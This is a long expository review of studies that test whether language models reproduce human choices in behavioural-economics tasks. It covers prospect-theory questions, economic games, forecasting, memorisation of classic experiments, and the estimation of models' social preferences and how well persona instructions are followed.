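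Preference questions have no correct answer of this kind. The benchmark is expected utility theory, which only rules out certain combinations of answers. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the first urn when red wins, and also when black wins. Under the theory, the first preference implies that they think red is less likely than black in the second urn, and the second preference implies the opposite, so no single estimate of the urn's contents can justify both. Psychologists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

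The label "rational" is more debatable here than for beliefs. Someone who thinks both urns offer the same odds can pick the first one twice without contradiction. The label is also debatable for the pair of questions about 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, where Bini and colleagues count answers as rational if the model takes the certain amount both times. Each gamble has the same expected value as the certain amount, so a subject who maximises expected money is indifferent and could give any combination of answers. A subject who likes risk would gamble both times, which is consistent, but would be classified as "other".

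The table shows the four large models' answers to the preference questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of rational answers and the second is the percentage of human-like ones; the remaining answers were neither.

| Bias | Human pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | Play safe with gains, gamble with losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
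| Loss aversion | Refuse a favourable gamble that could lose money | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Probability weighting | Buy both lottery tickets and insurance | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Narrow framing | Judge a purchase or gamble in isolation | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | Bet on the urn with known contents | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
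| Hyperbolic discounting | Become impatient when money is available now | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

GPT-4 and Llama gave mostly human-like answers to three of the six questions, Claude to four, and Gemini to five. None of the four models ever gave the human combination of answers on probability weighting, so even Gemini reproduced only part of prospect theory.

The results on the belief questions were different. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly every time, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were mostly right on eight and Llama 3 70B on five. When the models were wrong, they did not always make the mistakes people usually make. The question on base rates tests whether a subject takes into account how common something is in the population. Claude got it wrong all 100 times, but only 10 of those answers matched the usual human error.

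Across the families, the large models gave 27 percentage points more human-like answers to preference questions than their predecessors did, and 23 points fewer rational ones. On belief questions, they gave 41 points more rational answers and 33 points fewer human-like ones. Large models differed from small ones of the same generation in the same directions, although the 22-point difference in human-like answers to preference questions was not statistically significant.

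These averages rest on less information than thousands of answers would normally provide. In 18 of the table's 24 cells, all 100 answers fell into the same category, so repeating the question added almost nothing. The comparison between generations uses only six preference questions and four pairs of models. Bini and colleagues allow for this by clustering their standard errors by question, but that method is unreliable with as few as six clusters. The result on beliefs is more reliable because it draws on ten questions and the differences are larger.

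Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Recall of the training data could also produce this difference between preferences and beliefs, because textbooks that describe the hospital problem give the correct answer, but those that describe Ellsberg's urns mostly report which urn people choose.

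The trend towards more human-like preferences in newer models doesn't seem to have continued, at least for gambles. If it had, the models of 2025 and 2026 should show strong loss aversion and risk aversion. But in Ge and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, and most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested in 2026 gave losses barely more weight than gains. Those studies used different questions, so rerunning the original sixteen would be a better test. This would take only 1,600 requests per model, and Bini and colleagues say they want to build a public database of the questions for continuing evaluations.

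A model that combines human preferences with accurate beliefs is an awkward stand-in for human subjects. A real investor who dislikes losses may also see patterns in random price movements. A simulated investor that dislikes losses but does not see such patterns could trade quite differently from both a person and *homo economicus*.

### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also ran two tasks that are closer to financial work, using the six models in their study that could read charts. In the first, adapted from an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, a model received a chart of 40 values and forecast later ones. Each value was the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, called the persistence, plus a random shock. If the persistence is 0.4 and the last value was 50, the best forecast of the next value is 20. A forecast of 40 would imply a perceived persistence of 0.8. People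 tend to overestimate persistence, especially when it is low.

When forecasting the next value, the large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) made forecasts that implied roughly the true persistence. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. With a persistence of 0.4, a deviation of 50 from the mean should shrink to about 0.5 after five steps (50 × 0.4⁵), but their forecasts stayed too close to the latest value.

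The large models forecast the next value less accurately when the prompt described the type of process that generated the numbers. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts. A model can therefore share a human error but react differently when the task changes, and a comparison under a single set of instructions would miss this.

The labels "large" and "small" are doubtful for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, one of the three pairs. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but they list no size for GPT-4o and only an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. In their figures, GPT-4o also scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The differences within the Claude and Gemini families are better evidence for an effect of size.

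In the second task, models saw 1,000 charts of share prices and decided how much of 1,000 monetary units to invest in each share for a year. Bose and colleagues, who designed the experiment, had found that people invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. They identified those parts with an algorithm that predicts where people look. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models' investments depended more strongly on the returns shown in the eye-catching parts than the smaller models' did, and conclude that the larger models' decisions were more human-like.

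Their regressions support a weaker claim. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, high visual salience went with lower investment, the opposite of the human pattern. The estimated effect was also negative for two of the three large models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it was smaller, and in one case much smaller. Only the third, Claude 3 Opus, invested more in the charts with eye-catching gains, as the human subjects did.

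### Passing for one person

Mei and colleagues used the whole range of human choices rather than sorting answers by the majority human response, which ignores everyone in the minority. Their human data come from 88,595 people in more than 50 countries, mostly college and high-school students who had played economic games on a teaching platform. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 received the same instructions and played each role 30 times, in separate sessions.

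The set included four games besides the dictator and ultimatum games. In the trust game, an investor passes money to a banker, the amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four players choose how much to pay into a common pot, and each receives half of the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. The bomb game measures attitudes to risk. A player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one contains the bomb. Opening *n* boxes earns *n*(100 − *n*)/100 on average, which is highest at 50 boxes.

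To compare a chatbot with people, Mei and colleagues drew one of its choices and one human choice at random and checked which was more common in the human data. They repeated this 10,000 times. GPT-4 passed this test. Averaged over the eight roles, its choice was more common than the human one in 45 per cent of draws and less common in 31 per cent, with ties in the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, as its choice was more common in 30 per cent of draws and less common in 45 per cent. When they compared two human choices, each was the more common one in about 40 per cent of draws.

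The test rewards typical choices, even if a model doesn't reproduce the range of choices people make. Suppose 40 per cent of dictators give half, 30 per cent give nothing and the others are spread over many amounts. A program that always gives half would tie in 40 per cent of draws and win the other 60 per cent. It would never lose, although its behaviour would be less varied than a human population's. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who also knew how the chatbot behaves would pick out such a program every time.

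GPT-4 behaved almost like this program in some roles. It split the money equally every time as dictator and as proposer, and it usually opened 50 boxes in the bomb game. It did worse in the prisoner's dilemma and as an investor. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in the first round in 92 per cent of sessions, compared with 45 per cent of people. As an investor, it tended to risk half, while people preferred extremes.

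Mei and colleagues also fitted a simple utility function, a weighted average of the player's own payoff and the partner's. The best-fitting weight on the player's own payoff was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. This measure is biased towards 0.5 for dictators and bankers. They can't change the total payoff, so a player who weighs both payoffs equally is indifferent between all splits, and any split fits a weight of 0.5 perfectly. With a second formula that does distinguish between splits, the best-fitting weight was still 0.5 for the chatbots and rose for people, so the conclusion that GPT-4 was less selfish than most people still holds.

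### Variation between people and variation between samples

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, extended the comparison to models from five companies, with 50 valid answers per role. In the one-draw test, Llama 3.1 405B won most often, in 46 per cent of draws. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 30 per cent and lost 53 per cent, partly because it often offered the other player at least 90 of the 100 dollars in the ultimatum game.

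They also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each model's distribution of choices was from the human one. This is the average amount by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, so adding ten dollars to every offer gives a distance of ten. The five leading models were between 20 and 24 away from people. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 apart, much closer to each other than to any human population. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to people of all the versions tested, probably because its answers varied most. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also the model that failed Mei and colleagues' test.

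Wang and colleagues found the same tension in 2025 when they compared models from four families with the same human data, using five roles and 100 answers each. The middle column of the table shows the standard deviation of the choices as a share of the permitted range, averaged over the roles.

| Subject | Spread of choices | Roles in which the model passed the one-draw test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.231 | |
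| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 4 of 5 |

GPT-4o gave away exactly 50 dollars in all 100 dictator games and accepted as little as one dollar in all 100 ultimatum games. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like humans and that weaker ones fall short. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to pass for one person, but misleading if the aim is to simulate a population, because GPT-4o's choices had less than a quarter of the human spread. Llama's choices had close to the human spread, but they often fell on different values from the human choices.

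A model with a narrow spread of answers may still resemble a person, however, because its spread is between runs, while the human spread is between people. Mei and colleagues suggest that one person asked the same question repeatedly might vary as little as a chatbot does. Researchers can't test this cleanly, because people remember their previous answers. It is therefore fair to judge a single model by where it lies in the human range. If the model is supposed to replace a whole sample of people, the researcher has to add the missing variation.

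Adding demographic details to the prompt often doesn't bring models' answers closer to people's. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) recruited 143 people in the United States and gave models their age, sex, income, religion and other characteristics. The models' answers became neither more varied nor more human-like.

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, had more success with traits that bear directly on the choice. In their prompts, they rate the player from 1 to 5 on traits such as altruism or risk aversion, and they look for the combination of ratings that produces the choices closest to the human ones. They applied this method to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. With five levels each,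 these three traits give 125 different simulated players.

This is strong evidence that a model can produce the variety found among people, but weaker evidence that it resembles people by default, since Jackson and colleagues chose the ratings to fit the human data. They also interpret the traits carefully, because a prompt with a risk-aversion rating of 4 may reproduce someone's choices even if caution did not influence those choices.

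### How good the human numbers are

Researchers worry much more about noise in the models' answers than about noise in the human benchmark. Ross and colleagues compare GPT-4 with the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 for 25 graduate students. With a random sample of 25, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs from the eighth-lowest value to the eighth-highest, so any of the middle eleven values could plausibly be the median of the population the students came from. That population was also not typical of people in general, so a model that differs from this group may not differ from humans more broadly.

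Ross and colleagues' human data also come from three studies, and no group of people took part in all of them. Their comparison therefore cannot show how many people would combine, say, weak envy with steep discounting, as GPT-4 did. Studies in which the same subjects play several games, such as Blanco and colleagues', can answer this sort of question.

Comparing models with the majority human answer creates a similar problem, because many people do not give that answer. In Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 experiment, 84 per cent of one group took the certain amount in the 1,000-dollar question, and 69 per cent of a different group gambled in the 2,000-dollar question. If one group had answered both questions with these percentages, between 53 and 69 per cent of its members would have made both majority choices. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made both in every run. A model that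 scores 100 per cent human-like therefore always does what perhaps six in ten people do.

Even a model's ranking against people can depend on which people a researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues collected human scores on Afriat's efficiency index, a measure of consistency, from several budget experiments on risk. The average scores ran from 0.881 to 0.980. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953, so it was less consistent than the subjects of one study and more consistent than those of another. The experiments also used different budgets and numbers of decisions, which makes their scores hard to compare.

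Models play without real money, and their instructions often differ from those given to the human subjects. Unlike the original subjects, Bini and colleagues' models had to label their reasoning as intuitive or analytical, which may well encourage analysis. Mei and colleagues gave models and humans identical instructions, which removes one source of doubt, although their human subjects were mostly students playing in class.

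Asking new human subjects the same questions removes several of these problems, as Chen and colleagues did for their budget experiments and Ge and colleagues for their gambles. The wording, amounts and answer format then match, the data are recent, and the researcher has every individual answer instead of a published median. New data also let researchers compare people with people, as Mei and colleagues did. A model that differs from either of two random halves of the human sample by no more than the halves differ from each other is as close as can reasonably be expected.

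### Memorised experiments

Better human data doesn't help if a model has already learned the result in training. The papers by Kahneman, Tversky and Ellsberg are among the most widely discussed in social science, and Bini and colleagues kept close to the original wording so that they could compare the answers. If a model reproduces a published human result from memory, that is no evidence of how well it would predict a new one. When a model is used as an adviser, recalling the right answer to the hospital problem is harmless, but it may not help with an unfamiliar problem of the same kind.

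Researchers can test for memorisation by changing a classic question so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the hospital problem, for example, the correct answer changes from the small hospital to the large one if the question is about days on which between 40 and 60 per cent of the babies are boys. A model that still picks the small hospital is probably repeating a memorised answer. A second method is to keep the question's structure but change the story, which gives the model fewer cues for recognising the experiment. A third is to use a task that few people have written about.

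Gao and colleagues chose an obscure task, the 11–20 money request game, for an experiment they ran in early 2024. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to make it should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down counts as one more level of strategic reasoning. Asking for 19 instead of 20 costs one shekel, so it earns more on average if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the other player asks for 20.

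The typical request among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, three levels of reasoning down from 20. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each. Every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the human one. Requests were mostly 19 or 20 for all the models except GPT-3.5, whose requests covered the whole range and were more spread out than people's. GPT-4, though more advanced, was not closer to the human results.

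Gao and colleagues tested what the models remembered by asking each of them 100 times to reproduce the game's instructions. Almost none could. When asked for the instructions to the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, the models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The models did much worse in the unfamiliar game, although it tests the same skill, which suggests that memory had helped them in the beauty contest.

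The comparison can't settle the question, because the games differ in more than how well known they are. Some models also got the rules wrong. Two Claude 3 models treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more, and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrongly gave 12, 15 or 16 as the highest safe request. Such answers measure comprehension, and a competence test would have caught them. A model's inability to recite a game's instructions also doesn't prove that the game was missing from its training data.

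Changing the rules gave clearer evidence. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then choose 19 more often, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. In a second variant, every request below 20 costs the player the same amount. The choices of people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus hardly changed, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus therefore matched people in the second variant only because they did not react to either change. A test of whether models behave like people needs to include both rule changes that affect people's choices and rule changes that don't.

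Gao and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the original paper, which moved the models' answers closer to the published human ones, though a significant difference remained. When they trained a version of GPT-4o on the original subjects' choices and reasons, its answers became statistically indistinguishable from the subjects' answers. Gao and colleagues rightly treat this match as copying, since it doesn't show how the model would behave in another game.

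A new cover story is harder to evaluate without a control. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models over 100 rounds, without naming the game and with the two actions labelled "blue" and "yellow". People in an earlier experiment had cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28 per cent when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. When partners kept changing, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi Mini's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

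These models clearly did not reproduce the human reaction to changing partners. But a model could still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs in the prompt, even without the name, and Gao and Raffo did not run a version with the usual labels, so their results can't show whether the colours made any difference. The opponents were also copies of the model instead of people, so Qwen never faced a partner who defected.

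Horton and colleagues' division games showed that not every model simply reproduces its training data. Researchers have to test each experiment and model separately, and the results may become outdated. Gao and colleagues warn that their own results could change as soon as a model learns the 11–20 game from their paper. Randomly generated tasks are safer. Bini and colleagues simulated new series of numbers for their forecasting experiment, so the large models' accurate forecasts could not have come from memory.

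## Separating preferences from beliefs, and predicting behaviour in other games

When DeepSeek-R1 offered other AIs far less than it offered humans in high-stakes ultimatum games, it may have cared less about AIs or expected them to accept less. This ambiguity arises in most games with two or more active players, because a player's choice depends on both what she wants and what she expects the others to do. A researcher who mistakes an expectation for a preference will make wrong predictions when the partner or the rules change.

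### Different motives behind the same transfer

In the trust game, suppose the investor sends *x* of her ten dollars and the banker, who starts with nothing, returns a fraction *r* of the tripled amount. The investor ends up with

$$10 - x + 3rx$$

Every dollar she sends brings back 3*r* dollars. If she cares only about her own money, she sends everything when she expects *r* to be above one third, and nothing when she expects it to be lower.

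A generous investor might expect nothing back but give the banker's payoff a weight of 0.4 and her own a weight of 0.6.

| Investor | Expected return | Utility of keeping $10 | Utility of sending $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | half | 10 | 15 |
| Generous | nothing | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |

A selfish investor who expects the banker to return more than she sends and a generous investor who wants the banker to have the money might both send all ten dollars. A researcher can't tell them apart from the transfer alone, but could by removing the banker's option to return money. The selfish investor would then keep her ten dollars, while the generous one would still send them.

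A person with fixed preferences can also make opposite choices, depending on what she expects others to do. Suppose two players have ten dollars each, and every dollar in a common pot pays 75 cents to both of them. A player with a guilt parameter (β) of 0.5 expects her partner to contribute all ten. If she contributes nothing, she gets $17.50 and he gets $7.50, so her utility is 17.5 − 0.5 × 10 = 12.5. If she contributes everything, both get $15 and her utility is 15, so she contributes. But if she expects him to contribute nothing, contributing her ten dollars would leave her with $7.50 and him with $17.50, so she keeps her money. A researcher who saw only the second choice might conclude that she is selfish.

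### Asking models what they expect

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how much 20 models expect bankers to return in the trust game. They showed each model five earlier transactions, in which bankers received 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 dollars, and asked what fraction the next banker would return. If the model answered 0.4, for example, a program simulated five new transactions in which each dollar had a 40 per cent chance of being returned, and put them into a new prompt. They ran 270 of these chains per model, using nine different starting values, and each chain lasted 30 rounds.

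Each answer combines the five transactions with the model's prior. Each round uses new transactions but the same prior, so the starting value gradually stops mattering. If the model draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs, the answers eventually have the same distribution as its prior. If it gives its best estimate instead, the answers still have the right mean but their spread is too small. For a prior with a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, the answers would have a standard deviation of only about 0.08.

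Those two numbers are the human benchmark from a meta-analysis of trust games. On average, bankers returned 37.2 per cent of what they received, so a dollar sent brought back about $1.12. A selfish investor who expects this average should send everything, while one who expects 30 per cent should send nothing. Small differences in belief can therefore cause large differences in investment.

GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the distribution of human bankers' returns in the meta-analysis. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns, and the answers of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around two separate values. GPT-4.1's expectations are therefore fairly accurate, but they may not match what people expect, since people may misjudge how much bankers return. The human distribution also probably shows the averages of different studies, which would vary less than individual returns.

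Yan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1's measured prior predicts its choices as a banker after it sees one earlier transaction. Predictions based on that prior had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's choices. Predictions based on the human prior had a slightly lower correlation that also rounds to 0.82, and those based on a prior that treats every return rate as equally likely reached 0.79. Most of the fit must come from the earlier transaction, which all three predictions use, so this is weak evidence that the prior guides the model's choices.

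Expectations also depended on the partner. GPT-4.1 predicted that the banker would return about 18 per cent to an investor whom the prompt described as neither warm nor competent, and about 45 per cent to one described as both. An investor would lose money by sending it at the first rate of return and gain at the second, so a single belief per model is not enough to interpret its choices.

A model might also state one belief and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this that doesn't assume any particular utility function. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent probability of heart disease, then diagnoses one as ill and the other as healthy. If such diagnoses are right more often than chance, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

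GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setting and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 5 to 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Some of this reduction may come from noise, because if a model's stated probability varies from run to run, a decision from another run will add information even when the underlying belief is stable.

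Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Only one combination of model and task, Llama 4 Scout diagnosing children with fever, clearly broke this rule. A similar check in the trust game would show whether models invest more when they predict higher returns.

### Three dilemmas with a disclosed partner

A researcher can also tell the model exactly how its partner will behave, so the model doesn't have to guess. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this in October 2026 with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*). Each model played one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

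| Game | Meaning of the number | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Tokens contributed | Each token costs the contributor more than it returns to her, but also pays the partner |
| Collective risk | Tokens contributed | If the joint total misses a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept |
| Common pool | Effort spent on a shared resource | Total effort lowers the return on each unit and can exhaust the resource |

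The prompt stated the partner's rule. Some partners always chose the same number, and some copied the model's previous choice. Others cooperated but punished a selfish choice for one round. In the collective-risk game, some partners paid whatever the model had left unpaid in the previous round.

Even when a player knows what her partner will do, cooperating doesn't necessarily show generosity. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk game is 10 tokens and the partner contributes 5. If missing the threshold carries a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, a selfish player keeps 1 token on average by contributing nothing and 5 for certain by contributing the missing 5, so she contributes. If the risk is 30 per cent and she would lose only half, contributing nothing leaves her with 8.5 tokens on average, so she doesn't contribute. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the risk, the loss,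 the threshold and other conditions across 500 scenarios per game.

Choices also changed an environmental score, which was shown to the model but never added to anyone's earnings. In half of the possible versions of the public-goods game, contributing helped the partner and harmed the environment. This separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment, which would otherwise favour the same choice.

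### The utility function and the choice rule

Abels and colleagues describe a model's preferences with one function for all three games:

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_{\text{money}}\left[(1-s)X + sY\right] - \theta_{\text{gap}}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{\text{env}}E\right\}$$

Here *X* is the model's total payoff, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the environmental score. The partner's share *s* runs from 0, where only the model's own money counts, to 1, where only the partner's does. A positive θ<sub>gap</sub> means a dislike of inequality, and a negative θ<sub>gap</sub> means a liking for it. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, so they show relative priorities. A player with θ<sub>money</sub> = θ<sub>env</sub> = 0.5 and *s* = 0 would give up one token of her own for one point of environmental benefit.

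Without the environmental term, this function is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another form, except that it also allows a player to enjoy inequality or to help someone who is richer.

The second part of the method allows for imperfect decisions. A player may plan for all remaining rounds or look only at the current one. For each kind of planning, the probability of choosing the number *x* is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{V(x)}{\mu} + h \cdot \mathbf{1}[x = \text{previous choice}]\right)$$

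*V*(*x*) is the expected gain in utility from choosing *x*, and μ is the noise, as in other random utility models. The bracket equals 1 if *x* repeats the previous choice and 0 otherwise, so a positive *h* means a habit of repetition. The full plan also contains a discount factor δ, which reduces the weight of later rounds. The complete choice rule is

$$P(x) = (1-q)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(x) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(x)\right] + \frac{q}{11}$$

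where ω is the probability of looking only one round ahead and *q* is the probability of a lapse, in which all eleven numbers are equally likely. For example, suppose a full plan would lead to a contribution of 5 with probability 0.6, and a one-round plan with probability 0.1. If ω is 0.2 and *q* is 0.11, the prediction is 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.01, or 45.5 per cent.

A program then searches for the preferences and decision parameters that make the observed choices most likely. It assumes at the start that large departures from good planning are rare. Estimating both together keeps some mistakes from being counted as preferences, but it can't separate the two completely. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a low contribution may reflect little concern for the partner or a failure to plan ahead, and that different combinations of parameters can explain the same choices.

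### Generous in the tests, selfish in the games

The same three models also took fifteen preference tests, ten established and five new. In some, the model chose between two ways of dividing money with a passive recipient. In others, it split tokens between itself and an environmental organisation, or chose between taking money and retiring European emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers, with noise and lapses but without the parameters for planning and repetition, because each decision was separate from the others.

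Without a persona prompt, the partner's share *s* was about one half for all three models in the tests, but close to zero in all three games. In the tests, the models' choices therefore depended on the total payout and hardly at all on who received it, much like those of the models in Horton and colleagues' division games that favoured the largest total. The environmental weight was also high in the tests and much lower in the games, though not zero in every case. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both the tests and the games.

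The difference in *s* is large enough to reverse the predicted decision. If a contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each player, the contributor loses 0.25 and the partner gains 0.75. Ignoring the environment, a player should contribute everything if *s* is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below. The fit from the tests therefore predicts full contributions, while the fit from the games predicts none.

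Poor planning can't explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the fits from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially wide for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game.

The tests and games differed in other ways, however. Disclosing the partner's rule removes uncertainty about its behaviour, but a partner that follows a published rule resembles a computer program more than a person, which may give a model less reason to value the partner's earnings. The environmental outcomes also differed, since a donation or a retired emission permit is more concrete than points on an invented scale. Each game had only one description. The test results did not predict these choices, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference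 comes from strategic interaction itself.

### How closely models followed persona instructions

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 persona prompts, each describing a different set of priorities. One prompt said that only the model's own material outcome matters, and another that only the environment does. One described complete indifference, so it had no target weights. For the other 23, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public-goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. Across the games, the correlation was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse.

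These correlations are high, but they pool four kinds of weight and many extreme targets, so they can hide large distortions. The table compares some intended values with the average estimates.

| Preference | Intended | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (*s*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
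| Weight on inequality | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weight on the environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The models followed extreme instructions better than mixed ones. In the games, personas meant to give money a weight of one third had almost the same average estimated weight as those meant to give it one half, although the personas also differed in their other priorities. The estimates also showed some concern for the environment where the instructions had asked for none.

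The estimates for purely environmental personas averaged 0.76 but varied widely between games. They were 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public-goods game and only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The structure of the common-pool game may partly explain its low estimate. When the resource is full or has already collapsed, a change in effort may not affect the environment, and a model that then earns money will seem to prefer money.

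Instructions to be altruistic worked well here, unlike in some earlier work. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which models were assigned one of four preferences, and those assigned altruism followed it inconsistently. Both the models and the tasks have changed since then, so we can't tell which change explains the different results.

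### Predicting one game from another

A user who tells an agent what to prioritise may want to know whether its past choices help to predict its next ones. Abels and colleagues first tested this within each game, on scenarios they had left out of the fit. The estimated preferences predicted choices in these scenarios better than the intended preferences did, even after the researchers re-estimated noise, planning and habits around the intended preferences. Some departures from the instructions were therefore systematic.

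They then fitted all the parameters to one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a near-perfect planner that had the persona's intended preferences. In most cases, the transferred fit predicted the exact choice at least as often as the planner. The exceptions were Qwen's transfers to the common-pool game and Muse's transfer from the common-pool to the public-goods game, where the fit was modestly less accurate. Choices in the collective-risk game best predicted those in the other two, perhaps because that game combines the personal cost of contributing with the danger of a shared loss.

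So the estimates carry over, but perhaps not only because they capture preferences. The transferred parameters include noise and the habit of repeating choices, which could improve predictions even if the preference weights were wrong. The three games also share a format, with ten tokens per round, eleven options, a scripted partner and an environmental score. The tests look quite different, which may be one reason estimates from one game usually matched another game better than estimates from the tests did, especially for money and the environment.

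The transfer results also come from models with persona prompts, whereas the contrast between generous behaviour in the tests and selfish behaviour in the games comes from models without them. An explicit list of priorities in the prompt probably makes behaviour more uniform across games. Measuring how well the transfer works for a model with no persona would be useful, because that is closer to the way many people use these models.

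### The same dispute about human subjects

Abels and colleagues write that researchers trust these tests when people take them because the scores are reliable and predict behaviour when money is at stake. Economists have long argued about the second point. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List reported that they knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory behave similarly outside it.

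Levitt and List describe a person's utility from an action as the sum of a moral payoff and a financial one. The moral payoff depends on social norms, the harm to others and who is watching. Laboratory subjects know that a researcher is recording their choices, so they should behave more generously there than in an anonymous market. Levitt and List add that the context, the size of the stakes and the kind of people who volunteer can also change the results.

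Their best evidence comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. When buyers could not verify the quality and were unlikely to return, higher offers hardly improved it. Quality rose with price only when the dealer's reputation was at risk. Fairness therefore explains at most part of the dealers' behaviour in the laboratory.

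Anonymity had a similar effect in one dictator experiment. Under normal conditions, 22 of 48 people gave at least three of their ten dollars. When the experimenter could not link choices to individuals, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List note that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. But changing the options can also reduce giving. Dictators gave little when they could also take money from the other player.

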